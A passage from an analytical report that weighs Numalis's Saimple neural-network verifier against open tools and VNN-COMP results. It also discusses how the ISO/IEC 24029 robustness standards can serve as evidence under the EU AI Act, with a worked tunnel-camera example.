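Here M is a number larger than z can ever be in either direction. The constraints force a to equal z when θ is 1 and to equal 0 when θ is 0. This encoding is exact, but each neuron whose sign can change adds a switch, and 30 switches have more than a billion combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them without trying each one, but large networks are often still too hard to verify. Marabou uses a logic solver, but it is also exact and has the same difficulty with large networks. MIPVerify can also find the nearest input that changes the decision, which gives the true limit, whereas Saimple's delta max is only the limit of what Saimple could prove.

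Abstract interpretation, the method behind ERAN, PyRAT and Saimple, avoids these combinations and so works better on large networks, but it over-approximates the possible outputs. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −0.1 and 0.9, the usual zonotope rule allows outputs down to −0.09, although ReLU never produces a negative number. Over many layers, such errors can add up until the proof fails.

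α,β-CROWN and nnenum start with similar bounds and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. In the example, one case covers inputs below zero, where the output is exactly 0, and the other covers the rest, where the output equals the input. The impossible values disappear. α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron with straight lines, adjusts their slopes to tighten the result and handles many cases at once on a graphics processor. nnenum works through the cases geometrically and does best with few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. Both can still run out of time, since every split may double the work.

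These groups overlap. PyRAT uses abstract interpretation but also splits cases, and its team describes it as complete for ReLU networks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It is unclear whether Saimple splits cases automatically. This matters because splitting is the standard remedy for the kind of failure that stopped the dent test.

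### The consortium's tool grades

The MLEAP Consortium, which includes Saimple's vendor, Numalis, also graded ten tools. Saimple received the top grade for the stability of the trained network, the stability of the version that runs in the product, and relevance. No other tool received more than one top grade. The consortium based its grades on each tool's underlying method, its documentation and "our general knowledge of the tool", not on a head-to-head test.

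At least one grade looks wrong. The consortium marked nnenum as not applicable to stability, but nnenum competes on a 2022 benchmark that tests whether changing pixels alters an image classifier's decision. The consortium ranked Saimple and PyRAT first for scale because they can process networks with tens of millions of parameters. It gave no timings for the other tools, and the dent test shows that a tool can process a large network and still prove very little about it.

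The consortium says that only Saimple offers formal relevance analysis. This may be true in a narrow sense, since no other tool on its list produces a relevance picture with guaranteed bounds, but other verifiers can check related properties, such as whether a network is monotonic.

### The public competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, compares tools directly, which the grades do not. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The organisers ran them on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, and a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The table shows selected results.

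| Tool | Place | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | None listed |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 11 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

Saimple is not among these 13 tools or the seven that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025. The two lists don't rule out an earlier entry, but an old result would be of little use in judging the current version. PyRAT is closed-source and came third in both years, so keeping code secret would be a weak reason for Numalis to stay out.

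SuperSimple, whose developer deliberately left out case splitting, proved about a quarter as many properties as α,β-CROWN, which gives an idea of how much splitting matters. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the designers of some benchmarks had removed problems that simple methods could solve. Even so, a tool that only propagates bounds would probably do badly on these benchmarks.

Vibecheck, surprisingly, beat every established tool except α,β-CROWN. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A strong verifier now takes much less work to build than when Numalis started, so Numalis will need more than a working tool to justify its price.

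The competition has weaknesses too. Several organisers enter their own tools, although the result files and scoring scripts are public. Teams also tune their tools, so an ordinary engineer may get worse results. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

The network also limits what any tool can prove. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One of them classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of test images are still classified correctly when each pixel changes by up to two shades. ERAN's figure for the crater network was 12% at the same noise level. The images and tools differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but a team with many failed proofs should consider retraining before it buys another verifier.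 Even on the benchmark's networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, each with a 1,000-second limit.

### Is there a case for the commercial product?

There is a reasonable case for buying Saimple, but it rests more on convenience than on proven strength. According to the MLEAP Consortium, ERAN works easily only with the kinds of network in its own examples, and the crater test required significant changes to ERAN's code. Saimple has a web interface and handles support vector machines, which few of the other tools do. Numalis also lets customers install it on their own computers, which matters for classified work. A company without a verification specialist may save more in salaries than it spends on the licence.

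Open tools have public scores, and outsiders can inspect their code. They aren't always free to run, since α,β-CROWN needs a commercial solver for some problems and other tools need MATLAB. The consortium concluded that a single tool for every use would have to be an industrial product such as Saimple, but the consortium itself used three tools.

No independent or peer-reviewed evaluation of Saimple seems to be public. A web search returns Numalis's own material and papers about other tools, but it could have missed a study in a journal or conference volume. The MLEAP tests are at least two years old, and Saimple may have improved since.

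### What a buyer should ask for

Numalis could fill much of this gap with little effort. The competition's problems and testing platform are public, and the time limits for the main track add up to about 132 hours. A buyer could ask for Saimple's results on all the benchmarks, or on those closest to the intended use, such as traffic signs, wear in aircraft components or a simplified YOLO detector.

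Two benchmarks are especially useful for catching false proofs. SAT ReLU contains 100 problems with known answers. Half of the problems have counterexamples, so Saimple should never report a proof for them. SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding.

The most informative comparison would use the buyer's own network. The buyer should give Saimple, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT the same file, perturbation, time limit and inputs, and choose inputs that Numalis has not seen. The perturbation should increase until the tools start to fail, because a test at one shade may not show a difference between them. For each input, the buyer needs the result and the running time, plus any counterexample as a file that can be run through the network. The comparison should also include the hours engineers spent setting up each tool, since saving those hours is a large part of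 what Numalis sells.

Relevance needs a separate test. The buyer could train a network on pictures in which one class always has a small mark in the corner, then check whether Saimple shows that the network relies on the mark. The buyer should also run free methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM on the same pictures. If they reveal the mark just as easily, the buyer should ask what the formal guarantee adds.

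Finally, the buyer should ask whether the proof covers the software that will run in the product. Most verifiers analyse a mathematical description of the network, but the program that runs it can also have faults. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces 912 pieces of neural network code for testing tools that check such programs, and concludes that the tools' abilities need more study. For now, a buyer will probably need ordinary software testing as well as Saimple.

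## Using the ISO/IEC 24029 standards as evidence under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on how to assess the robustness of neural networks. A company can use the series to plan its tests and explain them to an authority. But the series contains no pass mark, and following it doesn't establish compliance with the Act.

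ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, develop the series in their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42. The parts share the title *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview, Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, and a draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers statistical methods.

### Part 1: the overview

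Part 1 is a technical report, which describes methods but sets no requirements. Statistical methods measure a network's performance on data, such as its error rate on hazy pictures. Formal methods, such as Saimple's, provide proofs. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on expert judgement, so another team may not be able to reproduce the result. Engineers usually combine them in a workflow of six steps:

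1. State the robustness goals, and the metrics and criteria for deciding whether the network meets them.
2. Plan the tests and write a protocol that covers the data, the methods and the record-keeping.
3. Run the tests, in the real world or in simulation.
4. Analyse the results with the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret the analysis.
6. Decide whether the network meets the goals. If it doesn't, return to an earlier step.

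Step 6 allows a team to change its metrics after a failed test. This is sometimes right, because a metric can turn out to measure the wrong thing, but a team could also keep changing metrics until the network passes. A reviewer should ask for the first protocol and the reason for every later change.

Part 1 defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no network can do. EASA's guidance on machine learning limits this to foreseeable conditions. In the ISO documents, "stability" concerns only changes to the input. EASA also applies the word to training, meaning that a small change in the training data should not produce a very different network. The crater network was unstable in this sense, since its accuracy dropped sharply when it was trained on a tenth fewer images. A Saimple proof about the finished network would not have revealed that.

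### Part 2: formal methods

Part 2 is a full international standard and contains requirements. The engineer describes the network as a mathematical model, states a property and applies a formal method, which yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The engineer must describe the domain of use with clearly defined attributes. In one of the standard's examples, a network for capturing faces needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. Part 2 covers four properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. For stability, the engineer must state at least the input range, the output range and the expected property. Two networks are comparable only if they do the same task and the engineer checks the same objective on the same domain.

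Part 2 also acknowledges that a local guarantee doesn't extend to other test inputs. A global property holds for every possible input. Checking one is practical for a collision-avoidance network, because speeds and distances have known limits, but nobody can define all realistic photographs by setting limits on individual pixels. For an image classifier, a claim to have "verified the domain" with Saimple is therefore usually too strong.

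The assessment covers the network's whole life cycle. During design, engineers identify the features the network recognises and check how well it separates the classes. During validation, they cover parts of the input domain and measure the effect of perturbations. At deployment, they check whether less precise arithmetic or a different order of operations has changed the result, which is the problem Numalis's founders started with. In operation, they check the network's robustness on the inputs it now receives.

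### Part 3: statistical methods

Part 3 was still a draft in the latest public record. ISO lists it at stage 40.60, the close of voting, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, dates that stage to 28 April 2026. The project plan set a publication deadline of August 2026, but no published edition seems to exist. A test report written now should cite Part 3 as a draft.

The simplest method in Part 3 compares performance on normal and altered data. If a network classifies 96% of clear pictures correctly and 91% of hazy ones, the engineer compares the drop of 5 percentage points with a limit set beforehand. Another makes one specified change to every test input and counts how often the network responds wrongly. A third estimates the probability that a random input from a region violates the property being tested. Methods that measure how well the data separates or how much the output curves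 are used only to compare networks.

Sampling can cover smoke, blur and other changes that are hard to describe well enough for a proof. Part 3 also requires tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations, since a network may work in darkness or in rain but fail when it is both dark and raining. But samples can miss rare failures. If 3,000 independent samples produce no failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero.

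Under the draft's pass rule, a network counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, which makes no allowance for chance. Suppose the threshold is 1% and one of 200 test images fails, so the network passes with a measured rate of 0.5%. A network that really fails on 2% of such images would do at least this well in about 9% of tests. A careful team would instead compare the threshold with the upper end of a confidence interval.

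### What the user has to decide

The team applying the standards chooses the perturbations and thresholds. Part 3 requires the team to set thresholds in advance and justify them by the task, the context and good practice, but it gives no figures. Part 2 requires a defined input range but doesn't fix its size. A team could set the noise at a quarter of a shade, prove every decision stable and still say, probably truthfully, that its method follows Part 2.

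This freedom is reasonable because no single noise level would suit both a brain scan and a railway camera. But it means that "tested according to ISO/IEC 24029" describes a method, not a level of safety. The reviewer's most important question is where the numbers came from. For sensor noise, a team could film a motionless scene and measure how much each pixel varies. Part 3 recommends starting from the domain of use, for example by listing weather and lighting conditions, and later adding disturbances found in real data.

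### From Article 15 to a harmonised standard

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act sets no technical thresholds for them and leaves the detail largely to standards. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the request. The two organisations' joint AI committee, JTC 21, is addressing both items in a document series called the AI trustworthiness framework.

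A harmonised standard is a European standard which, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives providers who follow it a presumption of conformity with the law it covers. An authority then has to show what is wrong, whereas other providers have to demonstrate their compliance themselves. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, confirms that the presumption depends on publication in the Official Journal. An ISO standard alone therefore doesn't give providers this presumption.

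European adoption alone doesn't give a standard presumption of conformity under the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), JTC 21 adopted Part 1 word for word as a European technical report, but Part 1 is only an overview. JTC 21 also worked with ISO/IEC on Part 2. An old listing shows the European version of Part 2 at a preliminary stage in January 2023, and its current status is unclear.

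Numalis states on its late 2025 slides that the trustworthiness framework refers to the 24029 series, "which Saimple ensures compliance with". The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, notes that ongoing JTC 21 projects are confidential, so people outside the committee cannot easily check whether the framework refers to the series. The plan for the framework has also changed since the slides appeared. In May 2025, DIN, the German standards body, recorded the start of a single part on accuracy and robustness, but DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists robustness as a separate Part 5, begun on 4 August 2026. No draft of Part 5 seems to be public. Numalis may have seen a reference in an earlier text, and the new part may keep it, but the statement remains unconfirmed.

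The kind of reference would also matter, because a normative reference makes some or all of the cited document's content a requirement, while a bibliography entry is only suggested reading. The second half of Numalis's statement is wrong in any case, because Saimple can carry out an analysis that Part 2 describes but can't ensure that an engineer has chosen a sensible domain or justified a threshold.

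### Dates and scope

According to the October 2026 update of *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the Act's harmonised standards. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the published standard as EN 18286:2026. It concerns how a provider organises its work, so it wouldn't show whether a particular network is robust.

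The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because of this delay. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. JTC 21 started the robustness part less than 16 months before the first of these dates.

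Article 15 is less relevant to many of Numalis's known customers and partners than the company's slides suggest. The Act exempts systems made exclusively for military purposes, which covers MBDA's missiles, and leaves the requirements for aircraft and trains mainly to the laws of those sectors. Article 15 applies more directly to banking and medical software, but there is less public evidence of Numalis's work in those fields.

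### An example: a tunnel camera

Suppose a company sells a neural network that classifies pictures of a road tunnel as "clear" or "blocked", and a "blocked" result closes the lane. Annex III includes safety components in road traffic management, so the duties would apply from December 2027. For this type of system, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

| Article 15 point | What a Saimple report can support | Other evidence needed |
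|---|---|---|
| Suitable, consistent performance over the system's life | Comparison of network versions under the same settings | Reasons for the chosen level, and monitoring in the tunnel |
| Accuracy, with metrics in the instructions for use | Nothing directly, since a stable decision can be wrong | Error rates for each class on fresh pictures |
| Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Proofs for small, defined changes such as sensor noise | Tests with smoke, glare, a dirty lens and a frozen video feed |
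| Backup and fail-safe plans, where used | Nothing | Trials of a second sensor or a handover to an operator |
| Control of feedback loops, if the network keeps learning | New proofs after each update | Checks on the data it learns from |
| Cybersecurity | Proof that no attack within the stated pixel limit changes the decision | Tests of larger attacks, data poisoning, tampering and theft of information |

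The company measures its camera's noise and sets the perturbation at two shades per pixel. Before testing, it decides that at least 90% of the "blocked" pictures must be both correctly classified and stable. It tests 1,000 such pictures:

| Result at two shades | Correct at first | Wrong at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of stability | 690 | 10 | 700 |
| Counterexample | 40 | 10 | 50 |
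| Neither | 230 | 20 | 250 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The company can claim only 690 of the 700 pictures that Saimple proved stable, because the network misclassifies the other ten. If all 230 open cases are stable too, the true number is 920. The share is therefore between 69% and 92%, so it is still unclear whether the network meets the 90% goal. The company could try a more precise verifier on the open cases, search them for more counterexamples or retrain the network. Lowering the goal to 65% would be a misuse of step 6.

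Even a result of 92% would not cover smoke, which may be the greatest danger in a tunnel fire. The company needs statistical tests with real or simulated smoke, and a rule for what happens when the camera can't see the road. Article 15 explicitly allows backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness, so a second sensor may improve safety more than a larger proved region would.

The evidence for the cybersecurity row is also limited. A proof at two shades covers any attacker who alters pixels within that limit, even all of them, which is an advantage over testing known attacks. It doesn't cover someone who hangs a large poster in front of the camera. CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 is writing a separate standard for this part of Article 15, *prEN 18282*, which went out for comment in May 2026. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail, and attacks on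 confidentiality.

This evidence belongs in the technical documentation under Annex IV of the Act, which requires dated and signed test reports. Saimple's timestamps help with the date, but a responsible person still has to sign them. Where a provider has not applied harmonised standards, Annex IV requires a description of the solutions it used instead and a list of other relevant standards, which is where ISO/IEC 24029-2 belongs for now.

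### NoLeFa and AICET

Some high-risk systems need a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state authorises to judge conformity. These systems include certain biometric systems and products whose own safety law already requires a notified body, such as many medical devices. Numalis describes NoLeFa as a project to develop the framework for these bodies under the AI Act. Such a framework could be very useful, particularly if it included guidance for assessors on judging a choice of perturbation. Numalis's slides don't describe any test methods or results from the project, and the company's share of the work is unclear.

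Numalis offers AICET, the staff certificate based on AFNOR Spec 2401, for Article 4 of the Act. That article covers AI literacy, meaning the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. A certificate may help an employer document training, but it is not evidence that a network is robust. The Commission also proposed softening Article 4 in its Omnibus, so a buyer should read the amended article before paying for certificates on legal grounds.

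### Should a vendor edit the standard?

Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, names Arnault Ioualalen as editor of all three parts. David Filip led the ISO/IEC working group responsible for the series, so this evidence doesn't depend on Numalis. According to a speaker biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*, Ioualalen has been an SC 42 expert since 2018. The claim that Numalis as a company is a "major contributor" is plausible, but Numalis is the only source for it.

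An editor can shape a standard to suit what his company sells. The four properties in Part 2 are the same four that Numalis's slides advertise for Saimple. According to the MLEAP Consortium, only Saimple formally analyses one of them, relevance, so a customer who wanted formal analysis of all four would have only one supplier. The match doesn't prove that Ioualalen steered the text, because he would naturally both write about and build what he considers important.

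In the standard's defence, an editor can't adopt it alone. Committees work by consensus, and national standards bodies then vote. To pass, a draft international standard needs two thirds of participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Part 2 also allows solvers and model checking, so a company could use Marabou or MIPVerify instead of Saimple, and Part 3 describes methods that need no formal verifier. Industry editors are also common in this field. For example, Peter Deussen of Microsoft edited SC 42's guidance on AI risk management.

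These safeguards work less well when few people take part. Filip reported in October 2024 that the group had cancelled two meetings on Part 3 for lack of contributions. A national vote can stop a bad text, but it can't make up for missing experts. Europe has also weakened the safeguards to save time. The exceptional measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) let an AI standard skip the final formal vote if the earlier enquiry vote is positive.

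Outsiders also have difficulty seeing who takes part. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint from someone who asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. Publishing those affiliations would be an easy improvement. Until then, a buyer can limit the effect of any bias by having someone with no tie to Numalis set the perturbations and thresholds, and by accepting proofs from any suitable tool.
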